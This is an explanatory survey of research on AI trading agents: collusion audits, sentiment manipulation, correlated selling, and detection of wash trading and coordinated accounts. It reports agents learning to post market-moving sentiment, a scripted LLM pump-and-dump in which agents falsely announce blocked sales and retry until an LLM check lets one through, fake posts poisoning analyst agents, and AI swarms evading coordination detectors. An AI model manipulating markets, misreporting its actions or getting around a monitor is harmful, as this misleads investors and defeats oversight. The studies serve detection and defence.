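Tran and Yu take the narrower view. They call a cartel-like outcome collusive only if the other agents enforce it by responding to a cheater in a way that makes cheating unprofitable. Any rule that produces this response counts, so an agent that simply copies the other's price can enforce a cartel without any idea of punishment.

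They first place each outcome on an index. If B is the traders' combined intensity, the index is

(B − B_comp)/(B_cartel − B_comp)

where B_comp is 1.41 and B_cartel is 1.06 in the example. The index is 0 under competition and 1 under a cartel. They also audited agents in the two-seller pricing game, where a similar index runs from the competitive price of $1.47 to the monopoly price of $1.92. The index describes the outcome but not the reason for it, so their audit adds four checks.

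Tran and Yu copy a running market. In the copy, they replace one agent's action for a single round with a lower price or a larger order. Both versions then run with the same random draws, including those that a language model uses to pick its words, so any later difference should come from the cheating. For example, if both sellers charge $1.81 and one is forced down to $1.63 in the copy, a rival that matches the cut will charge $1.63 in the next round of the copy and $1.81 in the original. Its response is 1, meaning that it lowers its price by one dollar for each dollar of the forced cut.

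A seller that only maximises its current profit also lowers its price when the other does, by 29 to 44 cents for every dollar the other cuts, so a punishing seller has to cut by more than that. In trading, the baseline is zero, because an agent that doesn't punish has no reason to change its trading intensity.

Tran and Yu also ran copies without any cheating to see whether they stayed identical. For models run on their own computers, 94 to 98% of the other agent's actions matched. For models accessed through OpenAI's service, only 23 to 45% matched, which makes those results noisier but shouldn't bias them.

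**Placebos** are agents with no reason or opportunity to collude, such as a trader without a rival or an agent told to care only about the current round. If they hold back as much as the other agents, fear of punishment can't be the explanation.

**A change of scale.** If there is four times as much random trading, informed traders should place orders four times as large, and the index should stay the same whether they compete or collude. Likewise, multiplying every price by ten shouldn't change the index in the pricing game. A crude rule fails this check. Suppose two traders always order b times the value. With s as the standard deviation of the random orders, in thousands of shares, their index is

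4 × (1 − 1.41b/s)

With b = 0.88, this gives about −6 when s is 0.5, −1 when s is 1, and +1.5 when s is 2. The same rule therefore looks very competitive in one market and more restrained than a cartel in another. Two copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, followed this pattern closely, with indices of −5.1, −1.2 and +1.4.

To check that the audit detects punishment where it exists, Tran and Yu told some language models to punish cheating. The audit clearly detected the models' responses when they could see each other's orders, but when they could see only the total, the response was too small to distinguish from zero. These models also mistook random orders for cheating, so they often punished each other when none had cheated.

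### Cartel-like results, with and without enforcement

The table shows some of the agents whose outcomes were close to or beyond a cartel's. For pricing, the response is given per dollar of the price cut, and for trading, it is the change in intensity.

| Agents | Game | Index | Other agent's response | Did cheating pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learners | Pricing | 0.73 | 1.30 | No |
| Q-learners | Trading | 0.86 | 0.00 | Yes |
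| Small model trained with copies of itself | Trading | 1.18 | 0.00 | Yes |
| Small model trained against a price copier | Pricing | 1.17 | 0.00 | Yes |
| Small model trained against a cheater, first run | Pricing | 1.16 | 1.00 | No |
| GPT-5.2, without extra training | Pricing | 1.23 | 1.01 | Unclear |

The pricing Q-learners cut their price by more than the cheater had, which agrees with Calvano and colleagues' results. But they also cut it after the other seller raised its price. They seem to respond to any break in the pattern, which happens to make cheating unprofitable.

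The trading Q-learners held back almost as much as a cartel would, but when one was forced to cheat, it gained 23% of a round's competitive profit and the other didn't react. Algorithms that cared only about the current round held back even more, although they had no reason to fear punishment. When Tran and Yu let the algorithms also learn from what other orders would have earned, the index fell to about zero. Even an algorithm with no rival traded too little. These results suggest that the cause is the learning mistake that Dou and colleagues describe.

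The two studies agree less on punishment. In a market with little random trading, modelled on Dou and colleagues' setup, Tran and Yu's Q-learners responded to cheating too weakly to make it unprofitable, though the gain was only about 1% of a round's competitive profit. Dou and colleagues found that their algorithms had almost nothing to gain from small deviations, so the gap between the studies isn't large. Dou and colleagues' algorithms also gave each new experience much less weight, which should make one unlucky trade less damaging.

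### What small models learn from their rivals

Tran and Yu also trained language models by reinforcement learning. The model gives several answers in similar situations, and training makes the more profitable ones more likely. Most runs used Qwen3-0.6B, which is tiny by current standards. Before training, it set prices far above the monopoly level and ignored the other seller.

Some copies of the model that trained by trading with each other learned to order exactly the value they saw in their instructions. With 2,000 shares of typical random trading, this earned them as much as a cartel would. But the model did the same when it traded alone and when it had learned to optimize only for the current round, so it had picked up a habit rather than colluding. In a separate run with half as much random trading, it learned the same habit but earned only 30% of the competitive profit.

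With this habit, the price covers 47% of the gap to the true value when there are 2,000 shares of random trading. With 1,000 shares, it covers 94%, more than under competition.

In the pricing game, copies trained together learned to charge their cost plus 50 cents, close to the competitive price. When Tran and Yu multiplied all prices by ten, the copies still added 50 cents, although the competitive margin was now $4.73.

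Other copies trained against a simple program that always charged whatever the model had charged in the previous round. A price cut won customers for one round and then lost money, so the model learned to keep its price high. It learned to avoid retaliation without ever needing to retaliate itself. In the trading market, a model trained against a punishing trader also learned to hold back. When it then traded with its own copy, both held back almost exactly as much as a cartel, and neither responded to cheating.

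The third kind of rival charged the monopoly price but cheated in about half of the rounds by cutting it 10 to 25%. The model could stop the cheating for ten rounds by starting a price war, pricing well below the competitive level. This would have earned about 5% more than the best alternatives. Instead, the model learned to match each cut, which was immediately profitable but didn't stop the cheating.

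It hardly ever tried a price war, so it didn't learn to start one in response to a cheat. In each of nine training runs, it did so only 5 to 23 times in roughly 40,000 responses. Q-learners, which try every price, learned the price war in 49 of 50 runs, but they needed about 30 times as much experience.

Tran and Yu then replaced one in ten of the model's responses with a price war during training. After that, the model started price wars on its own in all four runs, but in three of them it did so only in situations like those where the researchers had forced one.

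### Same profit, different threat

After training, Tran and Yu paired each model with a copy of itself. The models trained against the price copier and those from the first run against the cheater both charged $2.00, which is twice their cost and just above the monopoly price of $1.92. Both pairs earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit. Their prices hardly ever changed, so a reader couldn't tell the pairs apart even from a complete price record.

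Under the pricing game's demand formula, each seller earns about $33 per round when both charge $2.00. If one cuts its price to $1.80 for a round, it earns $42 and the other earns $24.

Only the pair trained against the cheater enforces its high price. In that pair, the other seller charges $1.80 in the round after the cut, just as the first seller returns to $2.00. The first seller then earns $24, about $9.70 less than usual, so the cut loses it money overall. In the pair trained against the copier, the other seller stays at $2.00, so the seller that cut its price keeps the extra $9 and could cut again in the next round.

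The threat is weak because the gain from cheating is close to the loss that follows, so a seller that cares a little less about the future would still cheat. Price cuts of up to 5% paid off even when the other seller matched them, partly because $2.00 is above the monopoly price. Cuts of 20% lost money.

This helps explain why the nine training runs against the cheater gave mixed results. In four, a 10% price cut lost the cheater money, so Tran and Yu count those pairs as enforcing. In three others, the copies held the same high price and matched the cut, but the cheater still gained. In the other two, the copies drove each other's prices down to cost or below. With only nine runs, the true share of enforcing pairs could be from 14 to 79%.

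Tran and Yu also put a model trained against the cheater in the same market as one trained against the copier. Both charged $2.00, but the first matched the other's price cut, while the second ignored cuts. Forcing one seller to cheat therefore shows which of the two is keeping the price up, even when both charge the same.

### Models without extra training

Most companies would probably give a language model instructions instead of training it to trade. None of the models that Tran and Yu tested this way punished cheating in the trading market unless told to. Of 140 tests, including some on the specially trained models, two showed a significant response, about as many as chance would produce. The models without extra training also earned no more than the competitive profit, so they had no collusive profit to protect by punishing cheating.

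Some agents still looked like cartels on the index. GPT-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model, scored 1.2 to 1.4 when it could reason before it answered. With one rival in the market, it traded about half as much as it did alone. It also traded about half as much with two rivals, though competing traders should each order less when there are more of them. It seems to have followed a rule of thumb about sharing the market. GPT-5.5, a stronger model, traded at almost exactly the competitive level.

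Letting the traders talk didn't lead them to punish cheating either. When Qwen3-8B traders could send each other one message per round, about 80% of the messages proposed acting together. None contained a threat, and the other traders didn't respond when one cheated.

In the pricing game, only one of nine models, GPT-5.2, punished a rival's price cut. Tran and Yu tested it with Fish and colleagues' instructions. It matched a 10% cut in full, while a version told to care only about the current round responded about as much as an ordinary competitor would. Its written plans included "match the cut immediately next round (do not undercut)". But only two of eight pairs settled at cartel-like prices, and average profits were not significantly above the competitive level.

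Another result weakens the evidence of collusion from Fish and colleagues' GPT-4 sellers, which tended to follow each other's price cuts slightly. Tran and Yu found a pattern about twice as strong in gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, when they told it to care only about the current round. An agent with that goal has no reason to punish a rival, so prices that move together can't prove that sellers are enforcing a cartel.

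The models' responses were an equally unreliable guide to whether they would retaliate. GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46% of its responses and did retaliate. Other models mentioned them in up to 16% of their responses but never retaliated.

### What the test could miss

Tran and Yu trained only small models, with at most four billion parameters, for about 100,000 rounds. Larger models and longer training might produce agents that are better at punishing cheating. Tran and Yu tested GPT-5.2 only in the pricing game and GPT-5.5 only in trading, and they did not test other companies' leading models.

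Nearly all the games had two or three agents. The trading market had no order book, and agents couldn't build up a position over time. Dou and colleagues designed their model with hedge funds and professional trading firms in mind, so it may not describe a prediction market full of partisans and gamblers. Neither study found collusion in a live market.

A test that forces an agent to cheat for only one round would also miss agents that punish only repeated cheating. And an investigator can't copy Polymarket with all its traders. An exchange could ask owners to submit their agents for testing in a simulated market, but it would have to trust that the simulation was realistic.

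Tran and Yu also suggest comparing forced deviations across similar real markets. Rasooly and Rozzi's random trades on Manifold show that experiments in real markets can be cheap. To test for enforcement, the investigator would need to persuade the owner of one suspected agent to let it trade more aggressively in randomly chosen markets, then check whether the other agents retaliated.

### A different remedy for each cause

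If agents enforce a cartel, a regulator can try to make cheating harder to see. Removing past prices from the algorithms' memory ended the punishment in Dou and colleagues' market. An exchange can't hide its prices without destroying the indicator, but it can hide who placed each order. In Tran and Yu's tests, even agents told to punish cheating couldn't do so reliably when they saw only the total. Polymarket's public record of trades by wallet might help agents police each other, but researchers need the same record to find manipulation, as the study of the Bitcoin contracts showed.

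Agents that hold back only because they expect retaliation are easier to deal with if none would actually retaliate. A newcomer that trades more aggressively can then take the extra profit, and the others will either lose business or learn to compete. An exchange could encourage this with lower fees or a subsidy for new traders. A court would find such agents harder to deal with, because none of them punishes the others.

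A shared learning mistake calls for better training methods. Each owner has a good reason to correct the mistake in their own agent, since an agent that trades more will earn more as long as the others still hold back. But if every owner corrects it, they all lose the extra profit, so they have no reason to organise a joint correction. An exchange that wants accurate prices does have a reason to get the mistake corrected, and it could test agents for it without proving that anyone colluded.

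Fixed habits are the hardest to judge from one market, because the same habit can make prices less accurate in one market and more accurate in another. An owner can find them by running the agent with different amounts of random trading before it goes live. If many owners use the same model, an exchange would want to know how much of the trading comes from that model, since all its copies may have the same habit.

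## Trading agents that promote, follow and copy

Copies of one model can share a trading habit without communicating. Agents that can write messages can also move a price by persuading others to trade. In a pump-and-dump, manipulators buy shares in small companies, spread false information to raise the price and sell at the peak, as Nam and Skillicorn (2023) describe in *Detecting Pump&Dump Stock Market Manipulation from Online Forums*.

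The scheme depends on followers. In the earlier example of an automated market maker with 1,000 shares of each kind, a trader who spends 105.5 units raises the price from 0.50 to 0.55. If nobody follows, the trader can sell the shares for at most 105.5 units. If followers spend another 257 units and raise the price to 0.65, the trader can sell the same shares for about 126 units, a gain of 20% before fees. If the true probability is still 0.50, the followers' expected loss is about 43 units.

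### An agent that learned what to post

A trading agent may learn to promote its own trades without being told to. In *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (2025), Byrd let two agents trade in a simulation that replayed real Nasdaq orders. Byrd later published the work as *The Accidental Pump and Dump* (2025).

The first agent learned by trial and error. About every 30 seconds it chose two numbers, one for how many shares to buy or sell and one for how positive to sound about the stock. A small language model turned the second number into a social media post. The agent's reward was the percentage change in the value of its portfolio since its last action. Byrd gave it no other goal and no information about what either number did.

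The second agent, the follower, read a random sample of recent posts about once a minute, worked out whether the mood was positive or negative, and traded in that direction.

When the first agent could post, its average profit rose by about 50%, from $533 to $803 per trial. The follower's average loss grew by 14%, from about $17 to $20. Byrd concludes that the agent had learned to set the tone of its posts so that the follower's trades helped it. Byrd didn't tell the agent to manipulate anyone, but did give it an audience that believed the posts it read and couldn't learn to be more careful.

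The evidence is weaker than the 50% suggests. The first agent's profit rose by $270 while the follower's losses grew by less than $3, so hardly any of the extra profit came from the follower. Profits also varied a lot between trials, and $270 is about 1.4 standard errors if all the trials count as independent. Byrd also measured profits on the same hour of trading the agent had practised on. In a test without the follower, the agent earned over $500 on the practice hour but only about $20 on a later part of the same day.

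In Davis Polk's *Agentic AI and securities law* (2026), the lawyer Joe Hall describes intent to mislead as the basis of manipulation law. That intent would be especially hard to prove here, because Byrd's agent had no information that it was writing posts.

### A scripted pump-and-dump

Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Says Yes*, studied a complete pump-and-dump, but they wrote the roles themselves. Ten copies of Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, traded on a simulated crypto exchange for 72 rounds. The researchers instructed a "whale" with $500,000 to launch a token, recruit a promoter, attract small investors and plan an exit, and they suggested calling the token MOON. They instructed the promoter to buy early, stir up enthusiasm and get out in time, and three retail traders to trust confident posts and rising prices.

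The agents chose only the wording, the timing and the individual trades, so the experiment shows how such a scheme unfolds but does not test whether agents would think of it themselves.

In the run that Li and colleagues describe in detail, the whale launched MOON in round 1, kept 35 million tokens and privately asked the promoter for "community momentum". In round 2 the promoter publicly predicted that the price would rise three- to fivefold, but privately planned to sell in round 5. A retail trader cited the promoter's post when it bought 1.8 million tokens, and its cash fell by about $4,000.

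In four of the eight runs, including this one, another language model checked each financial request before it reached the exchange. It could allow, flag or block a request, and flagged requests still went through. In round 3 it blocked sales by the whale and the promoter, but both still announced that they had sold. The whale tried to sell again in each round from 49 to 52, and the check blocked all four attempts. In round 53 the check only flagged the whale's next attempt, and the whale ended the round with no MOON left.

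Across the four runs, the check reviewed 5,435 requests. It classed 2,878 of them as suspicious and blocked 503.

| Suspected behaviour | Requests | Share blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Pump-and-dump | 452 | 45.8% |
| Exploiting a thin market to exit | 509 | 27.1% |
| Deceptive messages | 156 | 12.8% |
| Coordinated manipulation | 961 | 11.2% |
| Wash trading | 745 | 4.0% |
| Spoofing or front-running | 55 | 0.0% |

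A token's creator selling a large holding looks suspicious even in a single request. Coordination is harder to detect because it consists of messages and trades by several accounts. The check could read the requesting agent's recent messages but not the other agents'. It also couldn't block messages, so the promotion went ahead. The percentages don't measure the check's accuracy, since the same model decided both what was suspicious and what to block.

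The check may still have reduced the whale's profits, but two runs of each kind are too few to be sure. When the wider crypto market was rising, the whale's portfolio gained 5% and 9% in the two runs with the check, and 28% and 65% in the two without it. Li and colleagues don't claim that the scheme harmed anyone. After selling half of its MOON in round 3, the retail trader had slightly more cash than before it bought any.

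### Accounts that know their teammates

Li and colleagues told the whale whom to recruit. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025), from the University of Southern California and two other universities, tested how much agents need to know about each other to act as a team. They simulated a social network with 50 accounts. Ten had instructions to promote a political candidate and a hashtag, and the other 40 behaved like ordinary users.

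| What the ten campaign accounts had | Re-shares that went to each other's posts | Ordinary users' re-shares per campaign post |
|---|---|---|
| A common goal | 82% | 0.75 |
| A common goal and a list of teammates | 96% | 1.02 |
| Regular group planning as well | 94% | 1.19 |

Giving agents a list of teammates increased mutual re-sharing about as much as planning did, though planning brought in somewhat more ordinary users. The researchers ran each version only three times.

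The 82% matters as much as the increase because the ten agents favoured each other heavily before they knew they had teammates. Only nine of the other 49 accounts, or 18%, belonged to the campaign. The agents' common instructions were probably enough to make them like each other's posts, and an outsider could easily mistake this pattern for deliberate coordination.

### The square root of N

Agents can also move a price together without a common goal. Suppose each of N traders buys or sells 100 shares with equal probability. If they decide independently, most of their orders cancel out, and the standard deviation of the net order is 100 × √N shares. For 100 traders, that is 1,000 shares. If all 100 make the same choice, the net order is 10,000 shares, ten times as large.

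Real agents will usually be somewhere in between. If σ is the standard deviation of one trader's order and ρ is the average correlation between two traders' orders, the standard deviation of the combined order is

σ × √(N + N(N − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.1, the swing for 100 traders is about 3,300 shares. For 10,000 traders it is about 316,000 shares, compared with 10,000 if they traded independently. A small correlation matters more as the number of traders grows.

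In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) used an equivalent formula and estimated the correlation for seven language models. They gave each model 64 trading scenarios, removed the part of its orders that the gap between price and true value could explain, and compared the remainders. Their figures imply a correlation of nearly 0.5. At that level, 100 traders would produce about seven times the swing of 100 independent traders.

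More capable models were more alike, but models from the same developer were not significantly more alike than models from different developers. This is an early result, based on only seven models, or 21 pairs. If it holds up, using models from several companies will not make a market's traders independent.

Agents that behave alike can also make prices more accurate. In Ross and colleagues' simulated market, prices followed the true value more closely as language models replaced traders who bought and sold at random. The result reversed when every agent read the same false commentary claiming that the displayed value was 25 to 30% too high. When only language models traded, the average pricing error rose to five to seven times its baseline. But the commentary also told the agents to trade on the lower value, so the experiment mostly shows that they follow the same bad advice.

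### One headline and 200 sellers

Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, measured how similarly three models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Google react to news, then calculated how many such agents it would take to crash a market. Each model held 300 shares and responded to each of 108 market situations three times. Half the situations included an unsourced headline that US regulators were investigating the company's accounts.

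With the headline, the OpenAI model sold in 77% of cases and the other two in 100%, nearly always selling the whole position. Without it, the models behaved very differently. OpenAI's never traded, DeepSeek's often sold after large falls if it was already losing money, and Google's often bought after a fall. How similarly the agents behave therefore depends on the situation as well as the model.

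Wang and Saxena also tested the models on hoaxes that had moved real markets. All three sold every time they were shown the fake press release that wiped $2.2 billion off the market value of the technology company Emulex in 2000. When shown a 2013 tweet from a hacked Associated Press account about an attack on the White House, the OpenAI model nearly always held its shares, usually because the report needed confirmation. Google's model sold in only 28% of cases when the tweet named Barack Obama, and often mentioned the 2013 hack. When the tweet said "the President" instead, it sold in 96%. Obama's name had apparently helped it match the tweet to the old hoax, which would not help it with a new one.

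The simulated market had one stock worth $100, and other traders bought it whenever the price fell below that. Each agent held 300 shares and made a decision every four minutes, using the probabilities Wang and Saxena had measured. A crash meant a fall of at least 5% within the hour. With agents based on the DeepSeek model, the fake headline caused a crash in 2% of runs with 100 agents, 30% with 150, 92% with 200 and 100% with 300. The other models' results were within eight percentage points of these.

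These agents caused a crash because they all sold everything within four minutes. The market could have absorbed their shares at a slower pace. Two hundred agents held 60,000 shares, and a separate sale of twice that many over ten minutes lowered the price by only 2.6%. In one run with 400 agents, the price fell to about $91 and recovered within minutes.

Wang and Saxena then changed one condition at a time. This table shows how often the headline caused a crash in a separate set of runs.

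| Condition | 200 agents | 400 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Original setup | 93% | 100% |
| A mixture of all three models | 92% | 100% |
| Five different investor personalities | 4% | 100% |
| Headline reaches half of the agents | 0% | 100% |
| Twice as many traders who buy below $100 | 0% | 100% |
| Agents decide every one to ten minutes | 0% | 13% |

Mixing the models hardly helped, because all three sold in response to the headline. Varying the agents' timing helped most, but 600 agents with varied timing still caused a crash in 97% of runs.

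The thresholds apply to a fairly thin stock. In a market five times deeper, 1,500 agents were enough. That is about 1% of the agent accounts that the US brokerage Robinhood had reported by September 2026, but all 1,500 would have to hold the same stock and react in the same way. Far fewer would be enough in a prediction market with a few hundred dollars in its order book.

The attacker's cost is that of getting a false headline into the agents' news feeds. Wang and Saxena didn't estimate it. Someone who bet on a lower price beforehand could profit from the crash. With 400 agents, the agents' investors lost about 5% of their holdings.

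### How a false signal passes between agents

Wang and Saxena's agents read the headline directly. Many trading systems instead divide the work, with one agent reading social media and passing its opinion to another. Sua, Dong and colleagues (2026) traced a false signal through such a system in *Contagion on the Trading Floor*. Three analyst agents covered social media, news and company finances, and a coordinator combined their views. All four used GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, and the system traded Apple shares over one month of 2021.

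The researchers added fake posts to the ones that the social media analyst read. When the fakes were randomly positive or negative, they did little harm. When they were all negative and made up 75% of the posts, the analyst's forecast shifted by 1.41 points on the system's scale. The other two analysts' input limited the shift in the coordinator's forecast to 0.59 points, but the system's return for the month was still 4.4 percentage points lower. For a single agent that read all three kinds of information itself, the return was 5.4 points lower.

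A second coordinator reduced the loss to 1.4 points. These results come from five runs on one stock in one month. When the researchers repeated the test with another model, the loss was 6.1 points with one coordinator and 1.9 points with two. The single agent lost 4.7 points, but it still had the worst risk-adjusted return.

Dividing the work among agents doesn't help if they all rely on the same information. Wang and Saxena also tried a prompt in which analysts summarised the situation and a risk manager urged caution, but the models still sold on bad headlines in most cases. In Sua and colleagues' study, the other analysts could dampen the signal because they had evidence that the attacker had not touched.

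Sua and colleagues followed the signal within one trading system. Competing traders are more likely to pass it on through the price. In Ouyang and Sui's *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), language-model traders in a simulated auction expected recent price changes to continue. In Wang and Saxena's market, an outside sale lowered the price by 9.2% without any agents and by 17.3% with 400 DeepSeek agents, because the agents sold as the price fell. The OpenAI agents made no difference.

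Agents don't always follow the crowd. Ren and colleagues describe experiments in which language-model agents herded less than people did and relied mostly on their own information. In another study they cover, the models largely copied whatever analyst rating a report contained, even a fake one.

### Thousands of agents with real money

*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest record of agents together in a live market. For 21 days in February and March 2026, 3,505 agents traded their users' cryptocurrency in 12 memecoins, tokens that typically begin as internet jokes. Every agent ran the same model, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, though users could adjust its settings and write their own strategies.

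On March 1, 1,544 of the 3,454 active agents (45%) bought the same token, FEET, within an hour, with 441 purchases in the peak minute. AI involvement is certain here, unlike in the earlier cases from live markets. But the purchase counts don't show how far the agents moved the price or whether they were responding to each other. They might all have reacted to the same market data, which could be tested by rerunning each agent alone.

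Two of the other signs of herding could have arisen without it. Barton and colleagues counted 3,878 "sell cascades", in which at least ten agents sold within ten minutes. But the agents made about 300,000 transactions, or roughly 100 every ten minutes, so ten sales could often coincide by chance. The average overlap between agents' portfolios also rose from 0.30 to 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the platform regularly eliminated the weakest token, which left the agents with fewer tokens to choose from.

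A second platform from the same laboratory gives better evidence of why agents make similar choices. Its agents, which mostly traded play money at live prices, saw a list of the three assets with the largest gains, the three with the largest losses and the three with the most trading. They opened 46.5% of their positions in listed assets, compared with 8.9% if they had chosen at random. They were 1.75 times as likely to choose the third-largest gainer as the fourth-largest, which was just off the list. A manipulator who lifted an asset from fourth to third could therefore attract many agents at once.

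The laboratory built and ran both platforms, so it had an interest in the results, but many of them are unflattering. For example, only 16% of the memecoin agents made a profit.

In May 2026, the review *Agentic Trading* noted a lack of studies on how large numbers of agents together affect a market. Barton and colleagues' record fills part of that gap, but it covers only one laboratory's platforms. Economists have measures of herding that compare how often traders end up on the same side with how often they would by chance. Ren and colleagues found no study that had applied these measures to agents in a live market.

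## Finding coordinated accounts and making indicators harder to move

The laboratory behind the memecoin platform knew that every account belonged to an AI agent. Most exchanges and websites must work out which of their accounts are fake, and checking accounts one at a time works badly when fakes are rare.

Suppose a site has 10,000 accounts, 1% of them fake, and a test that catches 95% of the fakes but wrongly flags 2% of the real accounts. The test would flag 95 fakes and 198 real accounts, so banning every flagged account would remove about two real accounts for each fake.

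A second clue can help a lot. A flag is 47.5 times as likely for a fake account as for a real one (95% divided by 2%), which turns odds of 1 to 99 that an account is fake into odds of about 1 to 2. Suppose also that 40% of fake accounts, but only 1% of real ones, got their money from the same source as another flagged account. This second clue multiplies the odds by 40, to about 19 to 1, so an account with both signs has about a 95% chance of being fake. Multiplying the odds this way works only if the clues are independent. Typing like software and clicking like software, for example, are closer to one clue than two.

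The site can find the funding clue only by comparing accounts. *Beyond Disinformation* (2026) warns that studying accounts in isolation can hide coordination, and explains that detection relies on real users differing at least a little from each other. Investigators can compare the accounts' timing, funding, devices and targets.

Each of these has innocent explanations. Strangers who read the same headline may trade within seconds of each other, and fans of the same singer play the same song. Family members may share a bank account or a computer. Device evidence also becomes harder to interpret when people use AI agents. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) fingerprints web agents by the timing of their traffic, their network connections and how they use a browser. Such a fingerprint could show which agent software an account uses, but two strangers with the same software might look alike.

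### Wallets that trade with each other

Wash traders leave an unusually clear group pattern because they have to trade with their own accounts or with partners. *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading* (Sirolly, Ma and colleagues, 2026), by four researchers at Columbia University and Barnard College, uses this pattern to estimate how much of Polymarket's volume was fake. Fortune (2025) reported on the study in November 2025, and the figures below come from the paper's January 2026 revision.

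The method gives each wallet a starting score between 0 and 1. The score is the share of the wallet's volume in markets where it closed a position at least once, meaning that it got rid of at least 99.5% of what it had held. Wash traders do this constantly because they want to reuse their money. So do many honest traders, and the next step is meant to separate them:

new score = ½ × starting score + ½ × average score of trading partners

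The average gives more weight to partners the wallet traded with more. The researchers repeated the calculation until the scores stopped changing, which took 12 rounds. Two wallets that always close their positions and trade only with each other keep a score of 1. An honest day trader also starts at 1 but ends up at 0.65 if their trading partners' scores average 0.3.

The method then flags a trade if both wallets score above a cutoff. For each market, it uses the cutoff between 0.8 and 0.99 at which the high-scoring wallets trade least with everyone else. If outsiders are involved in more than 10% of those wallets' volume at every cutoff in that range, it flags nothing in that market.

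Sirolly and colleagues flagged 24% of all shares traded on Polymarket between November 2022 and October 2025. The weekly figure began to rise in July 2024, reached nearly 60% in December 2024, and was below 5% for most of the summer of 2025. By early October it was back at about 20%. Sports markets had the most flagged volume over the whole period, at 45%, compared with 17% for elections. Fewer than 10% of markets had any flagged volume.

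These are estimates, because nobody has a list of the true wash trades. If all markets use the same cutoff, the total is 18% with a cutoff of 0.99 and 29% with 0.9. The method found no wash trading in the main 2024 presidential markets, where the crypto research firm Chaos Labs had estimated that about a third of the volume was wash trading. Wash traders there might have mixed too much with other traders for any cutoff to separate them.

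Money transfers provide a partial check on the method. A wallet called "fengchu" sent about $5,000 to each of six other wallets within four hours, and the researchers traced further transfers to a network of 1,028 wallets. The method flagged 99.9% of the trading within that network. But it flagged none of the trades by another group of 1,816 wallets, whose central wallet always kept at least 3,000 shares and so never closed its position. The drop in mid-2025 could therefore mean that Polymarket stopped much of the wash trading, or that the traders learned to avoid the pattern the method detects.

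Fake volume was extremely cheap. The 1,028 wallets traded $407 million and lost $511 in total. Polymarket charged no trading fees at the time and didn't check identities. Many traders also expected it to launch its own cryptocurrency and give some to active users, which would have rewarded volume. The largest group had about 109,000 wallets, so its operators almost certainly used software, but the trades don't show whether any of that software was an AI agent.

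### Busy markets with few offers

Wash trading makes a market look deep without adding anything to the order book. In a market on the size of the Republican margin in Pennsylvania, two wallets passed 7,291 shares back and forth 90 times in half an hour, creating about 656,000 shares of volume. Only two other trades took place in that time. Someone trying to push the price would still have faced the same few offers from real traders.

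The way volume is displayed can exaggerate this further. The market for one candidate in Romania's 2024 presidential election had a volume of 326.5 million shares, nearly all of it flagged. The shares cost a fraction of a cent each, so the trades were worth only $2.6 million, but Polymarket put a dollar sign in front of the number of shares. Its home page also ranked markets by their volume over the past 24 hours, so fake trades could bring a market more attention. They may also attract AI agents, since the agents Barton and colleagues studied strongly favoured assets on a list that included the most traded ones.

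Sirolly and colleagues recommend looking instead at open interest, the value of all the shares in markets that haven't settled. A trader can use the same $1,000 to create any amount of volume, but has to leave $1,000 in the market to add $1,000 of open interest. But only the order book shows how far the next $100 would move the price.

### Accounts that share the same posts

On social media there are no trades between accounts to follow, so researchers look for accounts that share the same things. Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026), in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior integrating evidence*, describe a method with six steps:

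1. List the posts each account re-shared and the hashtags and web links it used, and drop accounts with too little activity.
2. Count how often each account used each item.
3. Compare every pair of accounts, giving more weight to rare items. If N accounts are in the data and n of them used an item, its weight is ln(1 + N/n). With 1,000 accounts, an item that ten of them used has a weight of 4.6, and one that 500 used has a weight of 1.1.
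4. Work out how similar two equally active accounts would be by chance, by dealing out the items at random 100,000 times. The share of random results at least as similar as the real pair is the pair's p-value.
5. Combine the pair's p-values for re-shares, hashtags and links, for example by multiplying them.
6. Combine each account's results across all its partners, and rank the accounts from most to least suspicious.

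The fourth step matters because busy accounts overlap a lot by chance. In data on a Cuban influence campaign, two pairs of accounts had almost the same hashtag similarity, about 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. Chance would produce this less than 1% of the time for the less active pair, but more than 90% of the time for the more active pair.

Silva and colleagues tested the method on nine campaigns that a platform had already identified. They measured the chance that it ranks a random campaign account above a random ordinary one, where guessing scores 0.5. The best version averaged 0.75. It scored 1.00 for a Venezuelan campaign and 0.97 for the Cuban one, but only 0.34 for one of the Iranian campaigns. Many accounts were also too inactive to be ranked. In a Chinese campaign, only 124 of the 699 accounts passed the first step.

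### Would a swarm leave traces?

In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) argue that AI agents will make this kind of detection much harder. They define a malicious swarm as a group of AI agents that have lasting identities and memories, work towards shared goals while varying what they write, adapt to people's reactions, need little human supervision and can operate on several platforms.

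They point out that detectors look for accounts too similar to be independent. Older bots were similar because their operators gave them rigid scripts, and writing something different for each account took too much work. A language model can give each account its own wording, slang and posting rhythm, so the accounts can pursue the same goal without the similarities that older detectors look for. The paper is a warning and does not test any detectors. It still recommends monitoring for coordination, mainly to make attacks more expensive and easier to discover.

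The opposing view is that a shared goal limits how different the accounts can be. Ballon (2026), in *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns*, reports that Orlando and colleagues want platforms to look less at individual posts and more at how accounts behave together. In their simulation, the ten campaign agents re-shared the same posts much more than ordinary agents did, even when they didn't know who their teammates were. Their average similarity was 0.28, compared with 0.11 for ordinary agents.

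This argument is stronger for votes and trades than for posts. A swarm can express an opinion in many ways, but every account used to raise a contract's price has to buy that contract or sell the other side, usually before some deadline. However, honest supporters of a candidate may do the same.

In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) tested both views by planting AI-written campaigns in real data from 195 Telegram channels. Each campaign had five to 20 invented channels, which published ten ordinary posts a day as cover and, in most tests, four posts with the campaign's message. The scores below mean the same as in Silva and colleagues' tests.

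| What the detector compares | Score against an easy campaign | Score after the campaign adapts |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | 1.00 when channels copy each other | 0.36–0.53 when each channel rewords the message |
| Timing | 0.95–0.97 when all post within five minutes | 0.42–0.54 when posts are spread over six hours |
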